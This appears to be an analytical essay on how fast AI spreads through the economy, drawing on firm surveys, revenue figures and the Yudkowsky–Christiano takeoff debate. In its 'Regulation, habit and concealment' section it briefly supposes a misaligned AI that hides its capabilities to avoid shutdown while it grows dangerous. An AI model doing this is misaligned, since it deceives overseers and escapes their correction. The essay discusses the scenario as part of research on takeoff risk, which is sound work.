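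In *Lab vs. Life*, the blogger Steve Newman reduces their thesis to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is for people to keep overseeing AI and maintain other safety measures. He adds that more capable AI would make that choice harder to sustain. He also suggests that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if a few nimble startups or lightly regulated countries outcompeted everybody else.

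Narayanan and Kapoor think markets will mostly reward companies for keeping AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo expanded carefully and leads on safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and later shut down. They admit that social media went differently. People can trace a crash to the company that made the car, but it is very hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed anyone, and neither competition nor regulators made the platforms cautious. An AI that quietly refused a small share of valid claims might be closer to the social media case.

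They don't rely on a person approving every decision either. In most settings, they expect such approval either to become a formality or to lose the company business to a less safe competitor. Because they still expect human control to last, their argument depends heavily on the audits and circuit breakers.

### Is diffusion an excuse?

A different objection is that people may be blaming slow diffusion when the AI can't do the job. Dwarkesh Patel put this to Anthropic's chief executive in a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and called diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

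Patel argues that if AI could really do people's jobs, employers would find it easier to take on than people. An AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and every copy can share what the others know. A company can also copy a model it has already vetted instead of risking a bad hire. Employers around the world go to much more trouble to hire people, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. They mostly haven't taken on AI instead, which suggests to Patel that it can't do those jobs.

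Patel also said he had spent years trying to build AI tools for simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from an interview transcript, and still hired people to do them. He rated the AI's work at perhaps seven out of ten. A human editor gets better over six months by learning what Patel and his audience like, but he had found no comparable way to help the AI improve.

Amodei replied that he sees two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and another, slightly behind it, in their diffusion through the economy. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which a developer can set up with very little effort. Startups adopt it many months before large companies do. In a large company, the legal, security and compliance teams have to approve it. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain the plan to lower-level managers, who roll it out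 to 3,000 developers.

This answers Patel's general claim well. Startups and large companies can buy the same product, so the AI's ability can't explain most of the difference in when they adopt it. Patel's comparison also leaves out the contracts, references, professional licences and centuries of employment law that help employers hire people and settle who is responsible for what. Little of this exists yet for AI agents. But Amodei's example explains a delay of months, not decades, and he agreed with Patel that existing systems were not basically at AGI.

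As evidence that AI is spreading quickly, Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Rapid sales growth doesn't prove that customers have reorganised their work, and he said that growth rate couldn't continue forever. He thought it about as likely as not that AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and suggested one or two years, or conceivably five.

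Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing power before it knows how fast customers will adopt AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if it bought enough for $1 trillion of annual revenue and took in $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He therefore bought less than his hopes for the technology alone would justify. He has a commercial interest in talking up AI, but he risked losing sales because he thought diffusion might be slow.

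Patel's point about learning on the job still stands after Amodei's reply. Amodei thinks models may manage without it by reading very large amounts of material for each task, and he saw a good chance that developers would make models able to learn on the job within a year or two. As Patel noted, programming may have been an unusually easy place to start, because a program's code already records most of what a newcomer needs to know. An AI would have a much harder time discovering an insurer's unwritten reasons for treating two similar claims differently.

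Researchers could separate the effects of slow diffusion from those of AI's limited ability by tracking firms that keep using the same model. If those firms got steadily more work out of it as they reorganised, slow diffusion was holding them back. If their use jumped when they switched to a better model and changed nothing else, the old model wasn't good enough. Most data mix the two effects because AI companies release new models faster than large firms reorganise.

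Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor all take diffusion seriously, but Amodei's position has a different implication for whether AI takes over most work before it becomes strongly superhuman. With a lag of one to five years, AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates would exist before most of the economy ran on it. If such AI then quickly became strongly superhuman, it would do so before taking over most work.

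### Where the two camps agree

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (November 2025) set out the views they share with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both groups accept that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that automating one part of a process will shift the bottleneck to another part, and that people will move to the work that remains.

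They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it were built and deployed by then, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can emerge only through long contact with the real world. Their counterparts expect it soon after AI automates AI research, and gave median dates between 2030 and 2035.

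According to the text published in the magazine Asterisk, both camps think AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 gives little reason to prefer either camp. Nobody in either camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't book a flight to London and tell the customer it was to Paris.

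The remaining disagreement is over how much useful work an AI with high test scores can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks some tests, especially those of AI research tasks, are good evidence of how close automation is.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since made some concessions about what agents can do. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied an existing system. They still counted the project among growing evidence that agents can work almost alone on certain tasks for very long periods. This fits their thesis, which never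 depended on AI progress stopping, but the thesis now relies more on the claim that barriers outside the technology will hold.

### What would count for and against the thesis

Much of the news about AI capabilities is not evidence for or against the thesis, which has to be tested in other ways. Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to treat GPT-5's disappointing reception as support for it, and said that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. They even describe the core of the thesis as almost tautological to people who already share their view of how technology affects society.

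The view that slow diffusion limits AI's effects would gain support if agents kept doing much worse on real assignments than on tests, and if the gap grew as test scores rose. It would also gain support if working hours spent with AI rose slowly in firms that had held AI licences for years, or if AI companies had to keep sending engineers to their customers. OpenAI already does this, for instance to help the tractor maker John Deere and individual farmers use AI to decide where to apply pesticide. The belief that markets reward firms for keeping control of AI would gain support if firms that gave AI authority early lost money or their licences to operate while more careful rivals grew.

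Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be evidence against the slow-diffusion view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they had seen no example of this, even where regulation was absent, and called the adoption rate a key measure to track. If one insurer let AI refuse claims without review and most of its competitors did the same within two years, that would suggest safety concerns slow adoption much less than they think. The claim that progress needs deployment would be weaker if an AI trained almost entirely in the lab performed well from its first week in a job with no checkable answers, such as managing a department.

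Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test, provided the tests are fair. In forecasting, an AI would have to beat trained teams with simple software at predicting events such as elections. In persuasion, it would have to get people to act against their own interests more often than skilled humans could. They don't accept charity donations as proof, since people often give money away willingly.

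The earliest evidence may come from AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected its automation to increase gradually, and METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's development has doubled in speed is compatible with that. Several more doublings in quick succession would be hard to call gradual, though they would affect only the first stage of the chain. It would be strong evidence against the thesis if hospitals, banks and government departments then reorganised around the resulting systems within a year or two.

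## How deeply is AI integrated today?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of firms using AI ranges from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. The estimates differ because researchers asked different people and defined use differently. The evidence on how deeply firms use AI is more consistent, and suggests that few have given it a large part of their work.

### Why the surveys disagree

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends about 200,000 businesses a survey that asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a builder who used a chatbot only for invoices could reasonably have answered no. The Bureau now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the two periods separately because the answers aren't comparable.

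Between 17% and 20% of U.S. firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had reached 24.6% by the two weeks ending 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page on the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Senior executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that the US figure was about 78%. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, puts the share of US firms using AI in the same months at only 18%.

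Firm size probably explains part of this fourfold gap. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI least, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%. The ONS suggests that estimates are also lower when surveys capture direct use by workers or departments than when they take a broad view of the whole company. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, which falls within the gap.

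In the European Central Bank's survey, the share of firms using AI depends heavily on how use is defined. In December 2025 the survey asked senior managers at 5,067 euro area firms to choose between no use, "very infrequent use or use in pilot projects", moderate use and significant use. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) reports that about 70% of firms used AI to some degree, with 33% using it rarely or experimentally, 31% moderately and only 7% significantly. Excluding the rare and experimental users lowers the share to 38%.

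In the British government's latest survey, 32% of businesses used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). The survey consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Across the wealthy countries of the OECD, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

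One of the highest figures comes from the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, according to *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Fullstory. McKinsey asks individuals about their employers, which probably gives large companies more weight than a count of firms would.

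Payment records measure AI adoption without depending on what people mean by "use". The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, which issues company payment cards. But the data cover only Ramp's customers. TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* reports that only 12.8% of the small British firms with credit cards from Capital on Tap paid for AI. Both datasets leave out free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

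| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Firms using AI | Evidence on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census, via Kent Applied | Businesses of all sizes, September–October 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% | 57% of users had AI in three or fewer functions in the winter of 2025–26 |
| UK government, via ABC Money | 3,503 businesses, January–April 2026 | At least one AI technology | 32% | 14% called AI highly or critically important |
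| ONS | UK firms with ten or more staff, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% | 10% of users used it extensively |
| European Central Bank, in Ferrando and colleagues | Senior managers at 5,067 firms, December 2025 | Anything from rare or trial use upwards | About 70% | 7% used it significantly |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives, November 2025–January 2026 | Any AI technology | 69% | Executives used it 1.5 hours a week on average |
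| McKinsey, via Fullstory | People at organisations of various sizes, 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | 44% were scaling it across the organisation |
| Ramp, via St. Louis Fed | Payment records, September 2026 | Paying for an AI product | Over 50% | Not measured |

### Broad use, shallow use

According to the ONS, 35% of British firms with at least ten employees use AI, and a tenth of those describe their use as extensive, which is only about 3.5% of all such firms. Since late 2023, the number of firms using AI has nearly tripled, but the average number of AI technologies each one uses has risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Counting technologies is a crude way to measure depth, because an insurer could go from drafting letters with a language model to settling every claim with it and still count as using one technology. The ONS therefore added a direct question about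 the extent of use, but has asked it only once.

Executives in the Yotzov survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week. An hour with AI may produce five hours' worth of work or none, so time spent is an imperfect measure of how much work it does. Still, AI would have to save executives an extraordinary amount of time in those 90 minutes to be doing most of their jobs. Executives may also use AI differently from their staff, particularly programmers, and people at AI companies use it far more.

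Larger firms' extra money and specialists seem to help them start using AI but not use it deeply. Ferrando and colleagues found some AI use at 87% of euro area firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 60% of those with fewer than ten, but the share reporting significant use was around 7% to 8% in every size class. That share varied much more by industry, at 28% in information technology and research and 4% in construction.

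Firms founded around or after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 were more likely to use AI intensively than middle-aged firms. This fits the idea that new firms can design their work around AI from the start instead of converting existing processes.

In a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 86% used AI, and 18% of those users (about 15% of everyone surveyed) said they had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The term "fully integrated" can make even heavy users look further along than they are, because a shop owner could honestly use it for software that helps with every order but makes no decisions. The respondents had also chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener on new methods than most small business owners.

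### What people hand over

Most firms that use AI use it to help employees with tasks rather than to take over those tasks. In the supplement to the US Census survey, 66% of firms using AI said they used it only to augment tasks. Among those that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Workers most often used generative AI for writing or editing, followed by searching for information and analysing documents.

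In Anthropic's data, businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate a larger share of their requests than people who use the chat app. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of the businesses' use as automation, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of chat use. The next edition of the Anthropic Economic Index put the chat figure at 45% in November, so people weren't steadily delegating more of their chat requests.

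*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in OpenAI's data. In about 56% of work-related messages, users asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or a piece of code, and in most of the rest they asked for information or advice. But in around two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked it to edit, translate or comment on text they had supplied. These figures predate the latest agents, so the delegated share has probably grown.

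Even a fully delegated request is weak evidence that the user has handed over authority, since someone who asks Claude for a finished contract can read every clause before signing it. The 77% is also a share of conversations, so a request for a birthday message counts as much as a request for a week's programming. It therefore doesn't measure what share of work, by wage value, businesses have delegated.

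### Why faster tasks don't always mean more output

Software is the best place to look for larger gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they produce. In a study by He and colleagues of 802 developers, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) doubled. Other people may still have to review each change, combine it with their own and test the result before customers get anything new.

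Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to an account that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. They found no corresponding increase in downloads, which suggests that users had little demand for the extra software.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a fraction s of the work becomes a times faster and the rest stays the same, output rises to

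1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

times its old level. An increase of 180% means a is 2.8. Output would then rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work of producing a release. Even if coding took no time at all, output could rise by only 56% before the remaining work limited it. The actual share may differ, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the additional code may never have been meant for release.

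Reviewing AI's output can also use up some of the time AI saves. In a survey that Fullstory cites, 80% of professionals who work on websites and apps said AI had increased the time they spent on review. Fullstory sells software to these professionals, so it isn't a neutral source, but it's easy to see how a manager who must approve every proposal becomes the bottleneck when an AI drafts ten times as many.

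Small time savings are also hard for a firm to turn into profit. Suppose letters take up 5% of the working time of an insurer's 200 employees and AI does nine-tenths of that work. Each employee gains just under two hours a week. Answering letters faster won't bring the insurer more claims, so it saves money only if it rearranges the work so that 191 people can do it. Otherwise the time may go into more careful letters or longer breaks, which could benefit customers and staff without showing up in the accounts. If competitors save as much, the insurers may all cut their prices, which helps customers but does little for revenue per employee.

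Half of the British firms that had adopted AI reported higher productivity, but the gains were generally modest, according to ABC Money. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. About 31% of the firms didn't use AI, so at most one in six of the firms using AI reported an effect. McKinsey found that 37% of respondents reported a positive effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, even though more organisations were scaling up AI.

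Across the euro area, Ferrando and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in productivity between firms that use AI and firms that don't, although users in information technology and research reported gains. They also cite Calvino, Costa and Haerle, who found that the productivity advantage of firms using AI shrinks after accounting for their employees' skills and existing technology. Some firms may therefore be using AI because they were already well run. The productivity J-curve offers a more optimistic explanation for the weak results, but the surveys don't measure the hidden investment that would confirm it.

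### Effects on jobs

Most firms haven't changed their headcount because of AI. Among British firms using it to improve their operations, 63% reported no change, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase, according to the ONS. Most of the rest were unsure or said the question didn't apply. More than 90% of executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment over the past three years. They expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

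A July 2026 survey by the bank Lloyds seems to contradict this, since 54% of 1,200 British companies said AI had created jobs, according to The Business Times' *AI is starting to create jobs in the UK*. But a firm that created a job for an AI specialist and left two clerical jobs unfilled would count as a job creator in the survey, even though it employed fewer people overall.

There are also signs of job losses. Bank of England staff found that firms using AI were becoming more productive but employing fewer people as a result, and hiring in Britain for occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, has slumped since 2022. AI probably wasn't the main reason at first, because only 12% of British firms with ten or more employees used it in September 2023, and high employment costs have also discouraged hiring. But firms may be using AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which would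 reduce opportunities for newcomers long before it caused mass redundancies, and would gradually make it harder for people to take the work back from AI.

### AI revenue compared with wages

What customers pay for AI gives a rough check on the surveys. On 29 September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters had reported in August, also from a source it didn't name, that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that makes about $135 billion. Patel's figure for what employers pay workers worldwide is more than $50 trillion a year, so

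$135 billion / $50 trillion = 0.27%

Patel's figure includes manual workers. If we assume that half of all wages go to cognitive work, the share rises to 0.54%.

The revenue figures are uncertain. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, not a full year's actual sales. The two reports also refer to different months, and the companies may account differently for sales through partners. Reports in mid-August put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion, and growing from that to $70 billion in seven weeks would be remarkable. Using the August figure for OpenAI, the companies' combined revenue equals 0.21% of world wages.

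The revenue may greatly understate how much work AI does, because AI is often much cheaper than people. If an insurer pays £45,000 for AI to write letters that staff would have been paid £4.5 million to write, the revenue is only 1% of those wages. The revenue also leaves out free chatbots, models that firms run on their own computers, and AI from Google and other developers. The ONS found that free software was among the most common ways for manufacturers, retailers and hotels to adopt AI.

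Other spending has the opposite effect. People pay for chatbots to plan holidays, and companies pay for failed experiments. Agents can also run up large bills doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

If each dollar of the $135 billion replaced $10 of paid work, AI would be doing $1.35 trillion of work. That is 2.7% of all wages, or 5.4% of cognitive wages if those are half the total. For AI to be doing half of cognitive work, measured by wages, each dollar would have to replace more than $90 of work. AI may be that cheap for some tasks, such as routine letters, so we can't rule out deep integration from revenue alone. But if AI were doing that much cognitive work, far more executives would presumably have noticed an effect on jobs or productivity.

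### How fast AI use is growing

AI is spreading among firms much faster than electric motors spread through factories. The Census Bureau's figure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% about eleven months later, which corresponds to a logistic growth rate, k, of roughly 0.5 a year. The British rise from 12% to 35% between September 2023 and June 2026 gives almost the same rate. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of firms takes about nine years, compared with 37 for factory motors. The doubling in the British government's survey implies closer to five years. These estimates all assume that every firm eventually adopts AI, and they count a firm that uses a chatbot once a fortnight as a full user.

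Lack of information is slowing AI adoption somewhat. About 80% of euro area firms underestimated how many similar firms had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. Ferrando and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which firms that were told the true figure raised the share of their investment they planned to spend on AI by nearly two percentage points. This supports the view that adoption spreads partly as firms learn about each other, and suggests that it could accelerate as AI use becomes more visible.

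Depth of use seems to be growing more slowly, though the evidence is thin. Fullstory reports that the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations used AI in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56% in a year. About two in ten said their organisations were scaling up agents, which are better suited than chatbots to taking over whole processes. In the Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, the share of AI users using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years, so some firms are moving on from marketing copy to more consequential work.

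Revenue has grown fastest of all. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, so the reported $135 billion would mean that it more than quadrupled in about nine months. If it quadrupled every year, it would pass 1% of current world wages within a year and reach 17% in three years, compared with about 2% in three years if it doubled annually. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, and revenue in the trillions would require customers to move much of their payroll or other spending to AI.

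Even optimistic plans for adoption are modest by comparison. The British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, published two scenarios in November 2026 based on research by Anthropic. In the more ambitious one, AI raises productivity by 57% across 12% of British work tasks by 2030, as ABC Money reports. In the moderate one, the gain is 35% across 4% of tasks.

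## Will slightly weaker AI transform the economy first?

AI can take over most desk work before it becomes strongly superhuman only if weaker AI is valuable enough for firms to reorganise around it, and if it stays at that level long enough for them to finish. Researchers have debated how likely this is since at least 2008, usually in terms of "takeoff". Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level to strongly superhuman, or when its effect on the world accelerates sharply.

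### One system or a whole economy?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did, with many firms improving different parts of it over decades. He thought no single project would get far ahead, because firms would buy or copy one another's advances. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers built AI with roughly human abilities, more computing power and the AI's own work on its design could carry one system far beyond everybody else in anything from a few hours to a few years.

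Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that this looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying. But the idea that AI will improve through many small contributions doesn't depend on copied brains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived it in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

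### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that because a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, somebody will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. He also argues that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect. If one system could make world output grow by 100% a year, an earlier one could probably have made it grow by 50%, and he expected the gap between them to be years rather than months.

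The obvious counterexample is the chimpanzee, which has a brain much like ours but nothing close to half our science or industry. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimps for doing science or designing technology, so a fairly small change could greatly improve those abilities as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make each system useful, so if a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably make it as soon as they can. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump when it finally hired salespeople, but few real companies would miss such an easy gain for long.

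Investors should have the same incentive. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the economy but not take over the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

If all this is right, strongly superhuman AI will arrive in an economy that weaker AI has already changed a great deal. That makes integration-first more likely, though Christiano didn't claim AI would be doing any particular share of the work by then.

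### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a way to tell who was right. In his definition, takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and "fast" otherwise. World output takes about 25 years to double, and doubling it in four would require growth of 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far quicker than the Industrial Revolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the words differently. According to the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

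The test measures deep integration only indirectly. Suppose half of all wages go to cognitive work and AI does half of that, or a quarter of all work. Even if AI did its share instantly and for free, and everyone it displaced moved to the remaining work, output would rise by only a third (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). So AI that is still roughly human-level could take over most desk work without output ever doubling in four years.

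Passing the test would be more informative. To double output just by speeding up existing work, AI would have to take over half of all work, including manual work. It could also double output by producing things nobody makes today, which would not count towards deep integration. Even so, an economy growing at 19% a year because of AI would very probably depend on it heavily.

### Almost the same technology, hardly any impact

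Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that incredibly powerful AI would always have some precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argued that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

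Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing after 10,000 rounds, but if each causes 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its original size. He thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, with very little happening just below it.

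Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. At some point people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people could alone. It might then take six months for AI research to double in speed again, then three months, and so on. AI would be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them, so he expected its impact to take around a year to double at that point, not weeks. This is gradual compared with what Yudkowsky expected, but still fast compared with how firms reorganise. If successive doublings took twelve months, six, three and so on, they would all fit within two years.

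They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly made computers much better at the board game Go. Yudkowsky regards it as a break in the trend. Christiano thinks it happened because a large company moved into a field where individual programmers had been setting the standard, and that such jumps will become rare once the whole industry is spending heavily. Yudkowsky answers that heavy spending on AI in general may still not fund the approach that matters, just as spending on transport did not fund the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

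According to a commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay about a sudden breakthrough outside today's language models, a new approach would probably work first on a huge computer cluster. The commenter expects somebody to use such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. This makes a jump from a basement project less likely, but a year is still very little time for an insurer or a government department to adopt AI.

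The historical examples can't settle the matter. Yudkowsky's examples show that an invention can go from useless to world-changing in one step, but he chose them for that reason. Christiano prefers the examples of chess programs, ships and world output, which improved steadily. Human intelligence is the most relevant case because it is the same kind of ability, but it is only one case, and evolution wasn't optimizing for it.

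### Regulation, habit and concealment

Yudkowsky also thinks that even if AI improved smoothly, laws, bureaucracy and reluctance to change would keep early AI out of most of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. AI that could build cheap houses would run into the same planning laws as human builders. Perfect translation software wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. He expects that the company that builds world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators might not approve the car before the world ends.

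World output might therefore stay on trend until strongly superhuman AI arrives. Yudkowsky thinks output tends to return to its trend even when individual industries change abruptly. An AI that could act without anyone's permission would face none of the obstacles that kept earlier AIs out of hospitals and building sites.

Strongly misaligned AI could also hide what it can do. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten summary, an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. If it expects people to shut it down once they realise this, its best strategy is to seem less capable for a year. The economy would then get less out of AI while its capability was rising fastest.

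Christiano had anticipated the point about delay. He expected AI of intermediate power to take an intermediate time to deploy, since current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast. Product cycles should shorten as AI gets better at building products and fitting them to customers' needs. He also named things that firms could improve without overturning housing or medical law, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and computer chips. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would.

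This answers the claim that there would be nowhere to deploy early AI. It is less convincing as an argument that AI would spread widely before becoming strongly superhuman, because it depends on deployment speeding up about as fast as capability. If capability doubled several times while an insurer waited a year for a regulator's decision, the system the insurer then installed would be far behind the best one.

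### Why fast growth can stay hidden

World output could give little warning that AI is about to dominate the economy, even without regulation, deception or sudden breakthroughs. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short online essay, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates.

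Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI produces 0.1, and AI's output triples annually while people's stays the same.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year | AI's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | – | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 100.3 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 100.9 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 102.7 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 108.1 | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 124.3 | 15% | 20% |
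| 6 | 72.9 | 172.9 | 39% | 42% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 318.7 | 84% | 69% |

In this example, AI's output triples every year. For the first three years, an economist looking only at total output could easily mistake AI's contribution for the growth of an ordinary good year. Three years later, AI produces more than two-fifths of total output, even though its growth rate hasn't changed.

AI's share of the total follows the logistic curve, where k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI output grows each year. If AI output triples each year, k is about 1.1, and the share rises from 1% to 50% in just over four years. The same rise takes about six and a half years if AI output doubles each year, and two years if it grows tenfold each year.

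The same model shows what Christiano's test depends on. Let A be AI's output as a fraction of people's, and let r be the number by which it multiplies each year. Total output doubles within a year when

1 + rA = 2(1 + A), or A = 1/(r − 2)

If r is 3, this first happens in the year that begins when AI's output equals people's. The total then goes from 2 to 4 times people's output. Four years before that year began, AI's output was 1/81 of people's and the total was about 1.01, so the total nearly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth of 3% a year in the rest of the economy is enough to complete that doubling, so takeoff counts as slow.

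If r is 4, the one-year doubling begins sooner, when AI's output is half of people's. By then, total output has grown only about 50% in four years, or 67% with ordinary growth included, so takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is close to tripling (r = 3). Takeoff can therefore be fast by this test even if AI improves smoothly, so a fast takeoff would not show that Yudkowsky was right about thresholds.

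Christiano evidently wrote a long reply to the essay, in which he accepts much of this. He raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but puts almost all of that on outcomes close to the line between fast and slow. He thought the output of general AI was already more than tripling each year, when its revenue was still in the billions of dollars.

He expected several things to slow it down. Building chips and data centres takes time, and investment can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. People and AI may also be complements, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. AI would then add much value while it still needed human help, and its effect on output would start earlier and grow more gradually.

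Another commenter expects slightly weaker AI to change the economy very little, because any step that still needs a person would hold back the rest until AI could do the whole job. There is some evidence for this in software, where AI has increased coding far more than releases of finished programs. If most work is like this, AI will add little until it can do whole jobs, and then much of its value will arrive at once.

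Christiano also saw a reason AI progress might speed up before the economy did. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of AI's work went into improving AI, progress could accelerate noticeably once AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

### What the years since 2021 have tested

The best-supported premise is that people will pay for weaker AI. In 2021 Christiano thought Codex, OpenAI's programming model, was an impressive demonstration but not yet useful. He guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would have made it at most about $160 million by 2025. Even if only a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue that year came from programming, that would have been nearly three times as much. Christiano was right that programming tools would become useful before AI became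 superhuman, but he underestimated how quickly they would.

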